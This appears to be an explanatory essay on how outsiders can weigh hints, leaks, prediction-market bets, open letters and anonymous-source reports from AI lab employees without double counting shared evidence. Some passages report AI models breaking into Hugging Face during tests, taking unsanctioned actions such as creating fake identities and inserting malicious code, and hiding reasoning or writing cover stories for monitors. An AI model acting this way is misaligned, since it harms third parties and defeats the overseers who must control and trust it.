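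Outsiders can test a claim if it gives enough detail. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had already achieved AGI. According to Futurism, he explained that he meant AI "better than most humans at most tasks", and said o1 made it even clearer that OpenAI had achieved this. Many people would reject his definition, but they could still test o1 against it.

### The January 2025 episode

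OpenAI had given outsiders some real evidence before the posts began. In *Prophecies of the Flood*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick of Wharton listed the scores OpenAI had published for o3 in December. The model solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems of which no earlier AI had solved more than 2%. Mollick also noted that almost nobody outside OpenAI had used o3, and that one of its best results had required a great deal of expensive computing.

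In early January, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, posted that he missed doing research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

On 16 January, Willison (2025) quoted a comment by the AI writer Gwern Branwen, who thought the main purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 solved a hard problem, OpenAI could remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the clean solution. That model could solve harder problems, and so on. Branwen suggested that OpenAI staff had become "almost euphorically" optimistic because they had watched this process work, and that they might feel the company had "broken out" and would soon have models that could automate AI research.

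Branwen's comment was his theory about why other people were excited. He later added that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to, and that he was trying to work out what its staff believed. Thane Ruthenis, who reconstructed the episode on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, found people passing the comment on as if Branwen had said that OpenAI was close to superintelligence.

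Several anonymous accounts on X, including one called Satoshi, posted as if they belonged to OpenAI insiders. They said a new model had frightened the company's researchers. After a news story revealed that OpenAI had built a specialised model for biology, the accounts added that the secret breakthrough concerned health and longevity. They later said superintelligence was weeks away. Ruthenis found no proof that any of them worked at OpenAI.

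Over the next four days,

- on Friday 17 January Noam Brown, a leading researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, complained of "vague AI hype" and wrote that the company had not yet achieved superintelligence,
- on Sunday Axios reported that an unnamed company would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents", and that several OpenAI staff had told friends they were "jazzed and spooked", and
- on Monday Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He asked his followers to "cut your expectations 100x", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

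*Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) traced the rumours partly to teasers by OpenAI employees, including Altman. Altman had therefore helped create the excitement he was trying to calm.

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on 23 January. It released a smaller version of o3 on 31 January and deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February. The full o3 followed on 16 April. These were real advances, and o3 in particular gave the staff good reason to be excited. But nothing OpenAI released in those months was superintelligent or could replace most workers. The hints had reflected steady progress, and readers who expected superintelligence within weeks were wrong.

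#### Who started it?

Ruthenis considered three explanations for the anonymous accounts: coincidence, a leak from a newspaper working on the biology story, and a publicity campaign by OpenAI. He leaned slightly towards the campaign, partly because he was sure that OpenAI had coordinated the Axios column. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI had announced a partnership with Axios the week before. The partnership is a reason to read the column sceptically, but it is weak evidence of a campaign. Brown and Altman also publicly played the rumours down, and strangers who wanted attention could have invented the anonymous posts.

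Ruthenis also wrote that he had found no named employee taking part in the hype. But McAleer and Altman had posted under their own names, so this part of the argument is too strong. It does hold for the more dramatic claims, such as superintelligence within weeks, which came only from anonymous accounts.

Together, McAleer's post, Branwen's theory, the Satoshi account and the Axios column showed only that people at OpenAI were excited about their reasoning models, which anyone who had seen o3's published scores could already have guessed. A reader could have counted four sources by the end of that week, but Satoshi may have had no source at all. Branwen was interpreting the mood of the staff, and Axios was describing the same mood from what staff had been telling friends. Fortune (2025) called the Axios column "rather breathless" and noted that it named nobody.

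### How one post becomes many in 2026

By August 2026 such rumours followed a regular route, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*. A rumour might start with "leo", a leaker with more than 34,000 followers whom Axios called reliable. Kim Isenberg, who posts as "Chubby" to more than 130,000 people, would pick it up. A writer, investor or chief executive would then add speculation, and everyone else would join in.

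After Chubby repeats leo's post, people who have never heard of leo see the same claim from several accounts they trust, even though it came from one source. Unless Chubby has checked the claim with someone else, the second post adds no evidence, and neither does the speculation that follows.

Claims can also sound more certain as they spread. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had finished training a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. About a day later, AI news accounts were sharing this with siren emojis. Axios also described how one OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's programming tool, led people to guess, some by numerology, when OpenAI would release a different product, the Astra model.

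Some accounts gather their own evidence. Tibor Blaho, for example, looks for unreleased features by taking software apart. If leo hears about a model from an employee and Blaho separately finds its name in an app, their reports are much closer to independent than leo's post and Chubby's repetition of it.

Traces in code and data can mislead too. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới của OpenAI* describes several from autumn 2026. One user's statistics page listed 19.8% of requests under "gpt-6.2-astra". Someone found a hidden label for Mythos 5.5 in the code of Anthropic's website, and it was gone the next day. A software project automatically added "claude-fable-5-5" to its list of models after detecting the name in a cloud catalogue, then removed it because nobody could confirm the source. Files supposedly from the training of the next Mythos model were fake; anyone could regenerate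 their contents from the file names.

Anthropic did release a model later in November, but thezvi called it Claude Fable 5.2 in *AI #194*. People had correctly predicted a new Fable model, but those who expected that release to be version 5.5 were wrong. The 5.5 label may still have referred to a real model that Anthropic was keeping for later.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such messages in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker knows something the listener needs to know but wants the listener to believe something slightly different, and the listener is aware of this. Crawford and Sobel proved that the speaker can then convey only broad categories, and that the further apart the two people's interests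 are, the fewer credible categories there are.

Suppose Priya knows the size of an unreleased advance on a scale from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely. She wants outsiders to think it is 10 points bigger than it is. If they believed any number she gave, she would add 10, so they can't take her numbers at face value. But she can still inform them with two vague messages, "minor" for an advance below 30 and "major" for one above 30. Outsiders assume 15 when they hear "minor" and 65 when they hear "major". If the true value is 20, Priya wants them to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, she does best to tell the truth and say "minor".

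If Priya wanted outsiders to overestimate the advance by 25 points or more, she would say "major" every time and they would learn nothing from it. Most lab employees gain very little by talking up the value of their shares, but some may want attention, recruits or recognition for their team. A listener can check whether the same person ever says "minor". Brown's caution in January 2025 was informative partly because he worked on the models everyone was excited about, and people might have expected him to praise them.

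Confidentiality is another reason hints are vague. An employee who would happily give full details may be allowed to say only that she had a good week at work.

#### When a signal costs something

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence argued that a degree can reveal ability that an employer can't observe directly. This works even if the degree teaches nothing useful, provided that studying costs able people less. In a simple version of his example, an employer pays 2 to workers it believes are able and 1 to others. If the degree costs an able person 0.75 and anyone else 1.5, only able people gain by getting one. If it cost everyone 0.75, they would all get one and the employer would learn nothing.

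Posting a hint takes almost no effort, and the risks tend to be greater for people with real information. An OpenAI employee who hints at a real breakthrough might lose her job for revealing a secret, but a stranger who invents one doesn't face that risk. Readers could discourage false hints by keeping a record of each person's hints and ignoring people who were often wrong, but someone posting anonymously can start again under a new name.

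Leaving a good job is a bigger sacrifice than writing a post, but it is hard to say what it signals. In August 2026 mtslive argued in *The Lab Vibepocalypse* that a run of departures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggested some scepticism among people who knew the technology well. But according to the same newsletter, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat left Google to start a company that would build self-improving AI. That looks more like confidence in the technology combined with doubt about Google's place in the AI race. mtslive conceded that happy people also leave great companies.

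### How much should one hint move a listener?

The value of a hint depends on how often staff would hint even if no major advance were coming. Suppose a lab's staff post hints in 90% of the months before a major advance and in 60% of other months. The likelihood ratio of a hint is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance of a major advance next month should raise that to about 27% after seeing a hint.

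Suppose that five colleagues post hints after watching the same demonstration. The ratio for all five posts together is still about 1.5. A listener who treats the posts as independent would multiply five ratios of 1.5 together, get 7.6 and move from 20% to 65%. This is the same double counting that misled the engineer who heard about one demonstration from three people.

The number of people hinting may also be informative, since a spectacular result probably excites more of the staff. If at least five people hint in 30% of the months before an advance and in 10% of other months, then seeing at least five people hint has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of an advance. This ratio has to be estimated by comparing months in which many people hinted with the advances that followed, not by multiplying the ratio for a single hint.

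Silence can be more informative than a hint. In the same example, staff stay quiet in 10% of the months before an advance and 40% of other months, so a quiet month has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and should lower the listener's estimate of the chance of an advance from 20% to about 6%. In practice, people may go quiet for other reasons, such as the disclosure rules before a share listing. Companies also differ in how much their staff usually say. In January 2025, Branwen noted that Anthropic's staff were not saying much, but he thought this was nothing new because they had always had better "message discipline" than OpenAI's.

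How much a hint reveals also depends on what it is about. Kiến Thức listed Anthropic releases on 9 June, 1 September and 22 September 2026. Anyone who posted that summer that a new Anthropic model was less than three months away would have been right, even without inside knowledge. It would be harder to guess correctly that the next model could do something earlier ones could not.

### Hints and what followed them

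| Date | Hint, leak or claim | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Altman posted a photo of strawberries, after press reports of an OpenAI project called Strawberry | OpenAI released o1-preview, which came from that project, five weeks later | Hit |
| December 2024 | Altman posted "oh oh oh" | OpenAI announced o3 the next day | Hit |
| January 2025 | Named staff wrote that they knew how to build AGI or superintelligence | OpenAI released better reasoning models and agents | Unresolved |
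| January 2025 | Anonymous accounts said superintelligence was weeks away | It did not arrive | Miss |
| August 2025 | Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, a giant weapon in *Star Wars* | OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day, to many users' disappointment | Hit on timing, doubtful on size |
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems | The solutions were already in the literature | Miss |
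| March 2026 | Leaked drafts described Claude Mythos | Anthropic confirmed it, then gave about 50 partners access in April | Hit |
| August 2026 | Users thought Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 | Anthropic released it on 1 September | Hit |
| August 2026 | An employee's post about Codex led to guesses about Astra | OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | Too vague to score |
| August 2026 | Patel theorised that Mythos 2 was training Mythos 3 | Anthropic did not confirm it | Unresolved |

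Most of the clear hits concerned a release no more than a few weeks away. Employees usually know the release schedule, so their accuracy about next week doesn't show that they are reliable about 2028. The Mythos leak and the Fable 5.1 sighting were not staff hints, and Patel was not a lab employee.

#### The ten Erdős problems

The October 2025 claim was the easiest in the table for outsiders to check. It concerned problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which remain unsolved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, it began with a fairly modest post. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other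 OpenAI researchers echoed the claim.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

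Searching a large literature for forgotten proofs is useful, and Sellke's wording was close to the truth. The error came from changing "listed as open" to "unsolved". Several OpenAI employees agreed with the stronger version, but they were all relying on the same results. Bloom, one outsider who knew what the list meant, corrected them all within hours. He could do this because Weil had named a specific achievement, whereas nobody could have corrected a post saying only that the mathematics team had had an amazing week.

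Despite the mistake, the staff may still have been right about where AI was heading. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models were solving open mathematical problems by November 2026. A listener who had dismissed all such talk after the Erdős episode would have underestimated the next year's progress.

#### Why the table has no hit rate

The episodes in the table all attracted press coverage or long discussions online, and most are about OpenAI. People remember a cryptic photo if a famous model follows it and forget the ones that led nowhere, so the percentage of accurate hints calculated from these ten rows would probably be too high. The scoring is also generous to vague posts, since almost any model released in the weeks after Altman's strawberry photo could have passed for what he meant.

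Even a fair hit rate would not show how informative hints are. If a major release follows 80% of the months with hints and 80% of the months without them, hints provide no evidence that a release is coming. To estimate the likelihood ratio, researchers would have to choose a set of employees in advance, save all their posts, and have people who don't know what happened next decide which posts are hints. They would also need to define a major advance before looking at the results, for example as a certain rise on a public benchmark.

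### Does a bet tell you more than a post?

Some people with inside knowledge appear to have bet on what the labs would do. In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

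Unusual Whales, a company that analyses financial data, flagged 77 other positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspicious. These positions were bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

These are suspicions, and the method of flagging accounts favours winning bets, because a new account that bet heavily on the wrong date would look less like an insider's. Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, another flagged account bet that he would return, and made more than $16,000. But newspapers had already reported that the board was talking to him about coming back, so the bettor may have read the news.

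Still, a bet has the property Spence required. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if OpenAI launches a browser by Friday. An employee who has seen the schedule and is 95% sure of the launch expects to gain 55 cents on each contract. Someone who is only 20% sure expects to lose 20 cents. Either could post "big week ahead" for free, but only the first has a reason to buy. The purchase also implies that the buyer puts the chance above 40%, and a post rarely gives even a rough number like that.

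Bets can be double counted as easily as posts. The 13 new accounts might have belonged to one employee, or to 13 people whom the same employee had told. Either way, the bets reflected what one employee knew about the launch date. An outsider can read the market price without counting accounts, but traders may push the price too far if they mistake 13 buyers for 13 separate sources. Money can also make hints less honest, because someone who has already bought the contract can post an exciting hint, wait for the price to rise and sell.

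Prediction markets have a reason to welcome insiders, whose trades make prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reported that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had courted insiders, saying they provide a "signal". OpenAI, however, updated its policy to ban such bets explicitly. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) asked more than 100 companies about the practice and found that few had clear rules. OpenAI's ban protects its secrets and keeps employees from profiting at the expense of less informed traders, but it also means that outsiders hear more from employees who post without staking any money than from those who would bet on what they know.

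For a launch next week, a large bet is therefore probably better evidence than a cryptic post. This is less clear for AGI. An employee can look up a launch date, but no internal schedule shows when AI will be able to do all of a lab's research. A bet on AGI would rest on her own judgment, which may have the same errors as her colleagues'. Even with prizes at stake in their internal markets, Google's employees were too optimistic about their own company.

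## How should an outsider count insiders who agree?

Outsiders usually hear a mixture of hints, warnings, petitions and forecasts from lab employees, and have to combine them into one estimate. Sorting the statements by what they claim and where they came from takes longer than counting names, but it avoids counting the same information again each time someone repeats it. It usually leaves far fewer pieces of evidence.

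### Six steps

1. List the statements. Write down who said what, when and in which words, going back to the original rather than someone's summary.
2. Separate forecasts from warnings and demands, which answer other questions and so go on other lists.
3. Group the forecasts by the evidence behind them. Everyone who relies on the same demonstration goes in one group.
4. Note who had heard whom. If an employee is only repeating a colleague, put both in the colleague's group.
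5. Weigh each group once, according to how good its evidence is and how well its members could judge it. Add a little if several of them checked the evidence separately.
6. Look for evidence that outsiders can check, such as a public test result or a report by someone the lab doesn't employ.

Outsiders often can't tell what a person's forecast is based on, so a cautious rule is to count colleagues from one lab as a single group until there is some sign that they judged separately.

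Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, then finds twelve employees of one lab who seem to expect it. Five of them warned about danger or asked for regulation but gave no date. Of the other seven, four were impressed by the same internal demonstration, two were repeating the chief scientist, who had also relied on that demonstration, and one ran his own experiment.

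The outsider judges that the demonstration doubles the odds and that the experiment multiplies them by a further 1.5. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. If she had doubled the odds for each of the seven forecasts, she would have reached 97%. Another outsider might find the evidence stronger, multiply by 3 and 2 instead, and reach 60%. The two can then argue about how strong the demonstration and the experiment are instead of how many insiders agree.

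### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several rival companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress.

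Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signatories hadn't yet asked anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her they didn't want a pause. But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Anyone who relied on Gold's summary would have attributed to the signatories a demand they hadn't made.

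#### Who signed?

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 47% of these, OpenAI's 29%, Google's 17% and Meta's 5%. The list had grown to 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison.

The signers were a small fraction of each company's staff. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Trask divided that evening's signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. Employees who hadn't signed may have disagreed, disliked signing petitions or not yet seen the letter.

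Leaders signed at a much higher rate. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. The chief scientist of Meta AI and two senior figures at Google DeepMind also signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Employees of those two companies who signed were therefore agreeing with their employers. The published list doesn't show when each person signed, so outsiders can't tell whose names each signer had already seen.

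Some of the signatories were not insiders. They included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who may never have seen an unreleased model or its results.

#### Why the signatures are not forecasts

The letter contains no date or probability. Its sentence about automating AI research states only that companies believe they "could be close". People who put the chance of automated research by 2030 at 10% and at 90% could both sign it.

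Seventy people on akrolsmir's copy left comments, but few gave a date. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years but gave no probability. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. He was reporting other people's views, so his comment adds little evidence beyond theirs.

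The comments also show how differently people read the same text. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path that didn't include a slowdown negotiated soon.

Some people signed partly to show that others agreed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. This is a sensible reason to sign, but it means that a person may sign partly to add to the count.

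The organisers had to choose words that people with such different views could accept. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that "address emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers might think of better computer security while signatories thought of machines replacing humanity. thezvi defended the vagueness because it brought in more people and more important ones. Both can be right, but an outsider should then assume only that the signatories accept the mildest reading of the text.

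thezvi also thought the letter showed unmistakably that many lab employees expect automated research to speed up soon. That is probably true of many of them. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month, and his colleague Alex Cloud no longer wrote code at all. But these two comments describe what Claude was doing inside one company, and a hundred similar ones would mostly describe the same thing.

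The breach at Hugging Face was another shared influence, though its importance is uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the breach had started a broader change in thinking at the labs. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, said the people he knew at the labs had changed their thinking in June, before the breach, because of what they had seen in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reported his account but noted that it rested on personal experience.

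An outsider could reasonably sort the signatories into a handful of groups, with one for each company whose employees had watched its models take over research work and one for people who were mainly reacting to the breach. None of the groups offers a forecast that goes beyond "perhaps soon". Daniel Kokotajlo changed his published probabilities for how humanity will handle AI largely because of the letter, so adding his new figures to the signatures would count the letter twice.

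### Two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), which relied on far fewer people and named none of them. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models.

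According to Mills, the sources agreed that these models were far more powerful than anything on the market, and that researchers had found them difficult or impossible to contain in tests. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

They disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Multiple employees complained that executives were out of touch with the risks.

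OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said, adding that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

#### What happened in the retelling

Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) called Mills's sources "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees", although Mills had said that some of the people who described the debates were outside the companies. Novara's sub-heading also attributed the complaint about executives to all 24 sources.

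Novara's headline changed a conditional remark into a forecast. One researcher had told Mills that if the companies kept making models until the models were smarter than people, they "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The researcher gave no date, so Novara added the word "soon" itself.

The same remark appears in IBTimes UK, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, so someone who read all five articles would have read one researcher's remark five times.

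#### How many separate sources were there?

Mills didn't say how many sources worked at each company, how many had used the models themselves, or how many supported each claim. One source may have introduced her to the next. If twenty of them belonged to two safety teams that meet every week, they could all be describing the same few tests. Some may also have signed the July letter. Reporters have good reasons to withhold such details, but readers need those details to estimate how independent the sources were.

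An outsider can still check the claims one at a time. There is good evidence that stronger unreleased models exist. In August Anthropic described an internal "Model 2", apparently more powerful than its best Mythos model, and said it had no plan to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician has also used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check the proof without trusting anyone at Anthropic.

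Outsiders have also documented loss of control during tests, though with earlier models. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion independently and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and insert malicious code into an open-source project.

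The claim about hidden reasoning in the newest models rests mainly on the sources, because outsiders can't examine those models. The fear that executives will choose profits over safety is a prediction about people, and no test result could settle it now. An outsider might therefore accept the first claim, give considerable weight to the second and treat the others as serious but unconfirmed.

### Drawing a map of influence

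A drawing can help with the fourth step. Each statement goes in a box, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first statement influenced the second. A solid arrow needs a record, such as a reply, a quotation or the speaker's own account. A dotted arrow marks a guess. For the statements around September 2026, some of the arrows would be:

| From | To | Reason for the arrow | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
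| Hugging Face breach | Altman's July remarks on pacing AI | Altman linked the two | Documented |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | Hubinger's warning | Hubinger was replying to him | Documented |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Hubinger's second post | Hubinger wrote "I agree with Dario" | Documented |
| July letter | Amodei's essay | He had signed it, and called his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Guess |
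| Pachocki's warning, 6 September | Coxon's resignation | It came two days earlier, and Coxon had worked at OpenAI | Guess |
| Coxon's resignation | Amodei's essay | It came four days earlier, and Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon | Guess |
| Coxon's resignation | Altman's September remarks on delaying a share listing | Altman blamed growing fears about AI safety | Guess |

Counting only the solid arrows, the September statements have four starting points: Pachocki, Coxon, Amodei's essay and Altman. If every guess is right, all the statements trace back to Pachocki's warning or to the July letter, which he had also signed. An outsider who isn't sure about the guesses can estimate both ways and compare the results.

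A paper by 22 researchers, also from September, should be one box on the map rather than 22, because they agreed on a single text. Any arrow between the paper and one of the leaders is another guess unless one cites the other.

Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki and Dean Ball, four of the six people who gave warnings in September, were all on akrolsmir's list from July, so their warnings were not new conversions. An arrow also doesn't mean that the second person had no evidence of their own, and Hubinger had plenty.

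### Recovering what people thought separately

A lab could do some of this sorting by collecting private estimates before people discuss a result. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tried a version of this with 5,180 people at a live event. Participants wrote down private answers to questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed them in groups of five and agreed on an answer. Averaging the answers of as few as four groups gave a more accurate estimate than averaging thousands of private answers.

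That suggests a lab should record private estimates first, then let people argue in small separate groups before it averages their conclusions. The first step is hard when colleagues have talked about timelines for years. It is easier with a new result, if managers ask for forecasts before anyone posts the result on Slack. Also, the people in the experiment were answering factual questions, and their neighbours knew some of the answers, whereas nobody at a lab knows when AI will automate research.

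#### Correcting an average for shared information

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a way to correct the estimates of people who have seen the same evidence. They ask each person for their own estimate and a guess at the average estimate of everyone else.

Suppose hundreds of employees have seen the same demonstration, which points to automated research in 2028. Each also has separate evidence from their own work, which on average points to 2034. If each employee weights the two equally, their average forecast is 2031. The demonstration then has half the weight in that average, although it is one piece of evidence and the employees' own work provides hundreds.

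When they guess their colleagues' average, they know that everyone saw the demonstration, but they don't know what colleagues learned from their own work. Each person's best guess about that is his or her own forecast. The average guess is therefore halfway between 2028 and 2031, or 2029.5. The guesses lie closer to the shared evidence than the forecasts do, so the correction moves the average the other way:

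corrected estimate = 2031 + (2031 − 2029.5) = 2032.5

This correction is cautious. Someone who knew that people had given the demonstration exactly half the weight could double the adjustment and reach 2034. In several studies, Palley and Soll found that their method, pivoting, could be significantly more accurate than a simple average.

Lab staff could easily supply both numbers without revealing any secrets. But they need a fair idea of what their colleagues have seen, which strict secrecy between teams makes difficult. The method also assumes that errors in people's separate experience cancel out. If everyone's experience comes from the same model, and that model seems more capable than it is, a pivoted estimate will contain the same error.

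#### Surprisingly popular answers

In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy use a similar pair of questions for problems with a few possible answers. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "No, it isn't Philadelphia", therefore gets more votes than people predict, even if most people vote yes.

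The same could happen with the model that completed a research project after nineteen failures. Suppose a lab asks its staff whether the model can reliably complete such projects. Seventy per cent have heard only about the success, so they say yes and expect 90% of their colleagues to agree. The other 30% know about the failures and say no, but expect 75% to say yes. On average, the staff predict that 85.5% will say yes. Since only 70% do, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

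Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

The method doesn't require a record of past forecasts, so it can be used even though labs have published none. It does require enough respondents. With sixteen, as in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey, the measured share would typically differ from a true share of 30% by about 11 percentage points through chance alone. It also requires honest predictions, and staff who understand the method could change its result by giving false ones. Most importantly, some respondents must know something that the others don't, which is likely for a question about what a model did last week, but there may be no better-informed minority on a question about AGI in 2030.

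### Would this have dismissed insiders who were right?

One objection to this kind of counting is that people who share evidence are often right. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. They worked for one company and relied on the same records of damaged seals, so under a strict count their agreement would have counted as little more than one opinion. Managers overruled them, a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

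But the best reason to listen to the engineers was the damaged seals, not the number of engineers who agreed. Counting the engineers as one group would not have weakened that evidence, and ten more engineers who had read the same records would have made the case only slightly stronger. An outsider who dismissed them because they all worked together would have skipped the fifth step, judging how good the group's evidence is.

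A lower probability can also lead to the same decision. In the example with twelve employees, the outsider ended at 43% instead of 97%, but a government that would prepare for automated research at a 10% chance should prepare in either case.

The objection is stronger when insiders can't show their evidence. An outsider may then give their agreement too little weight because the most convincing result is secret. Labs can reduce this problem by letting trusted outsiders see the result, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its risk report.

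An outsider should count sceptics the same way as insiders. Ten economists who doubt short timelines because of the same study of slow adoption also count as one group. Jensen Huang called fears about the unreleased models a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware. He knows the industry well, but his company, Nvidia, sells chips to the labs, so he has a commercial interest in the industry's growth.

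### When agreement adds most

Agreement between rival labs is usually stronger evidence than agreement within one, because their staff use different models and answer to different leaders. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the July consensus was striking for this reason. But OpenAI had helped with the wording, and people move between the companies. Stephen McAleer, for example, had posted about knowing how to create superintelligence when he was a researcher at OpenAI, and he signed the letter as an employee of Anthropic. The letter also asked for tools to pace the whole frontier, not for any one company to slow down, so signing it didn't give rivals an advantage.

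Agreement between rivals would be more informative if one of them would prefer to deny the claim. An Anthropic researcher has little reason to flatter OpenAI, so if one publicly admitted that OpenAI's models were better at research, that would be good evidence.

Statements against a speaker's own interest are stronger evidence for a similar reason. Suppose an employee has a 60% chance of calling their lab's new model unsafe if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't, because such claims attract attention. Each statement then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5. If employees could lose money or a promotion by saying the same thing, those chances might fall to 20% and 4%. Outsiders would hear the statement less often, but it would multiply the odds by 5.

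An insider's interest isn't always obvious. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price in early trading on the day Mills's report came out, according to IBTimes UK. Other news may have caused the fall, but employees who hold shares do risk money by spreading alarm. But a source who is losing an argument inside a company may want public pressure to help win it.

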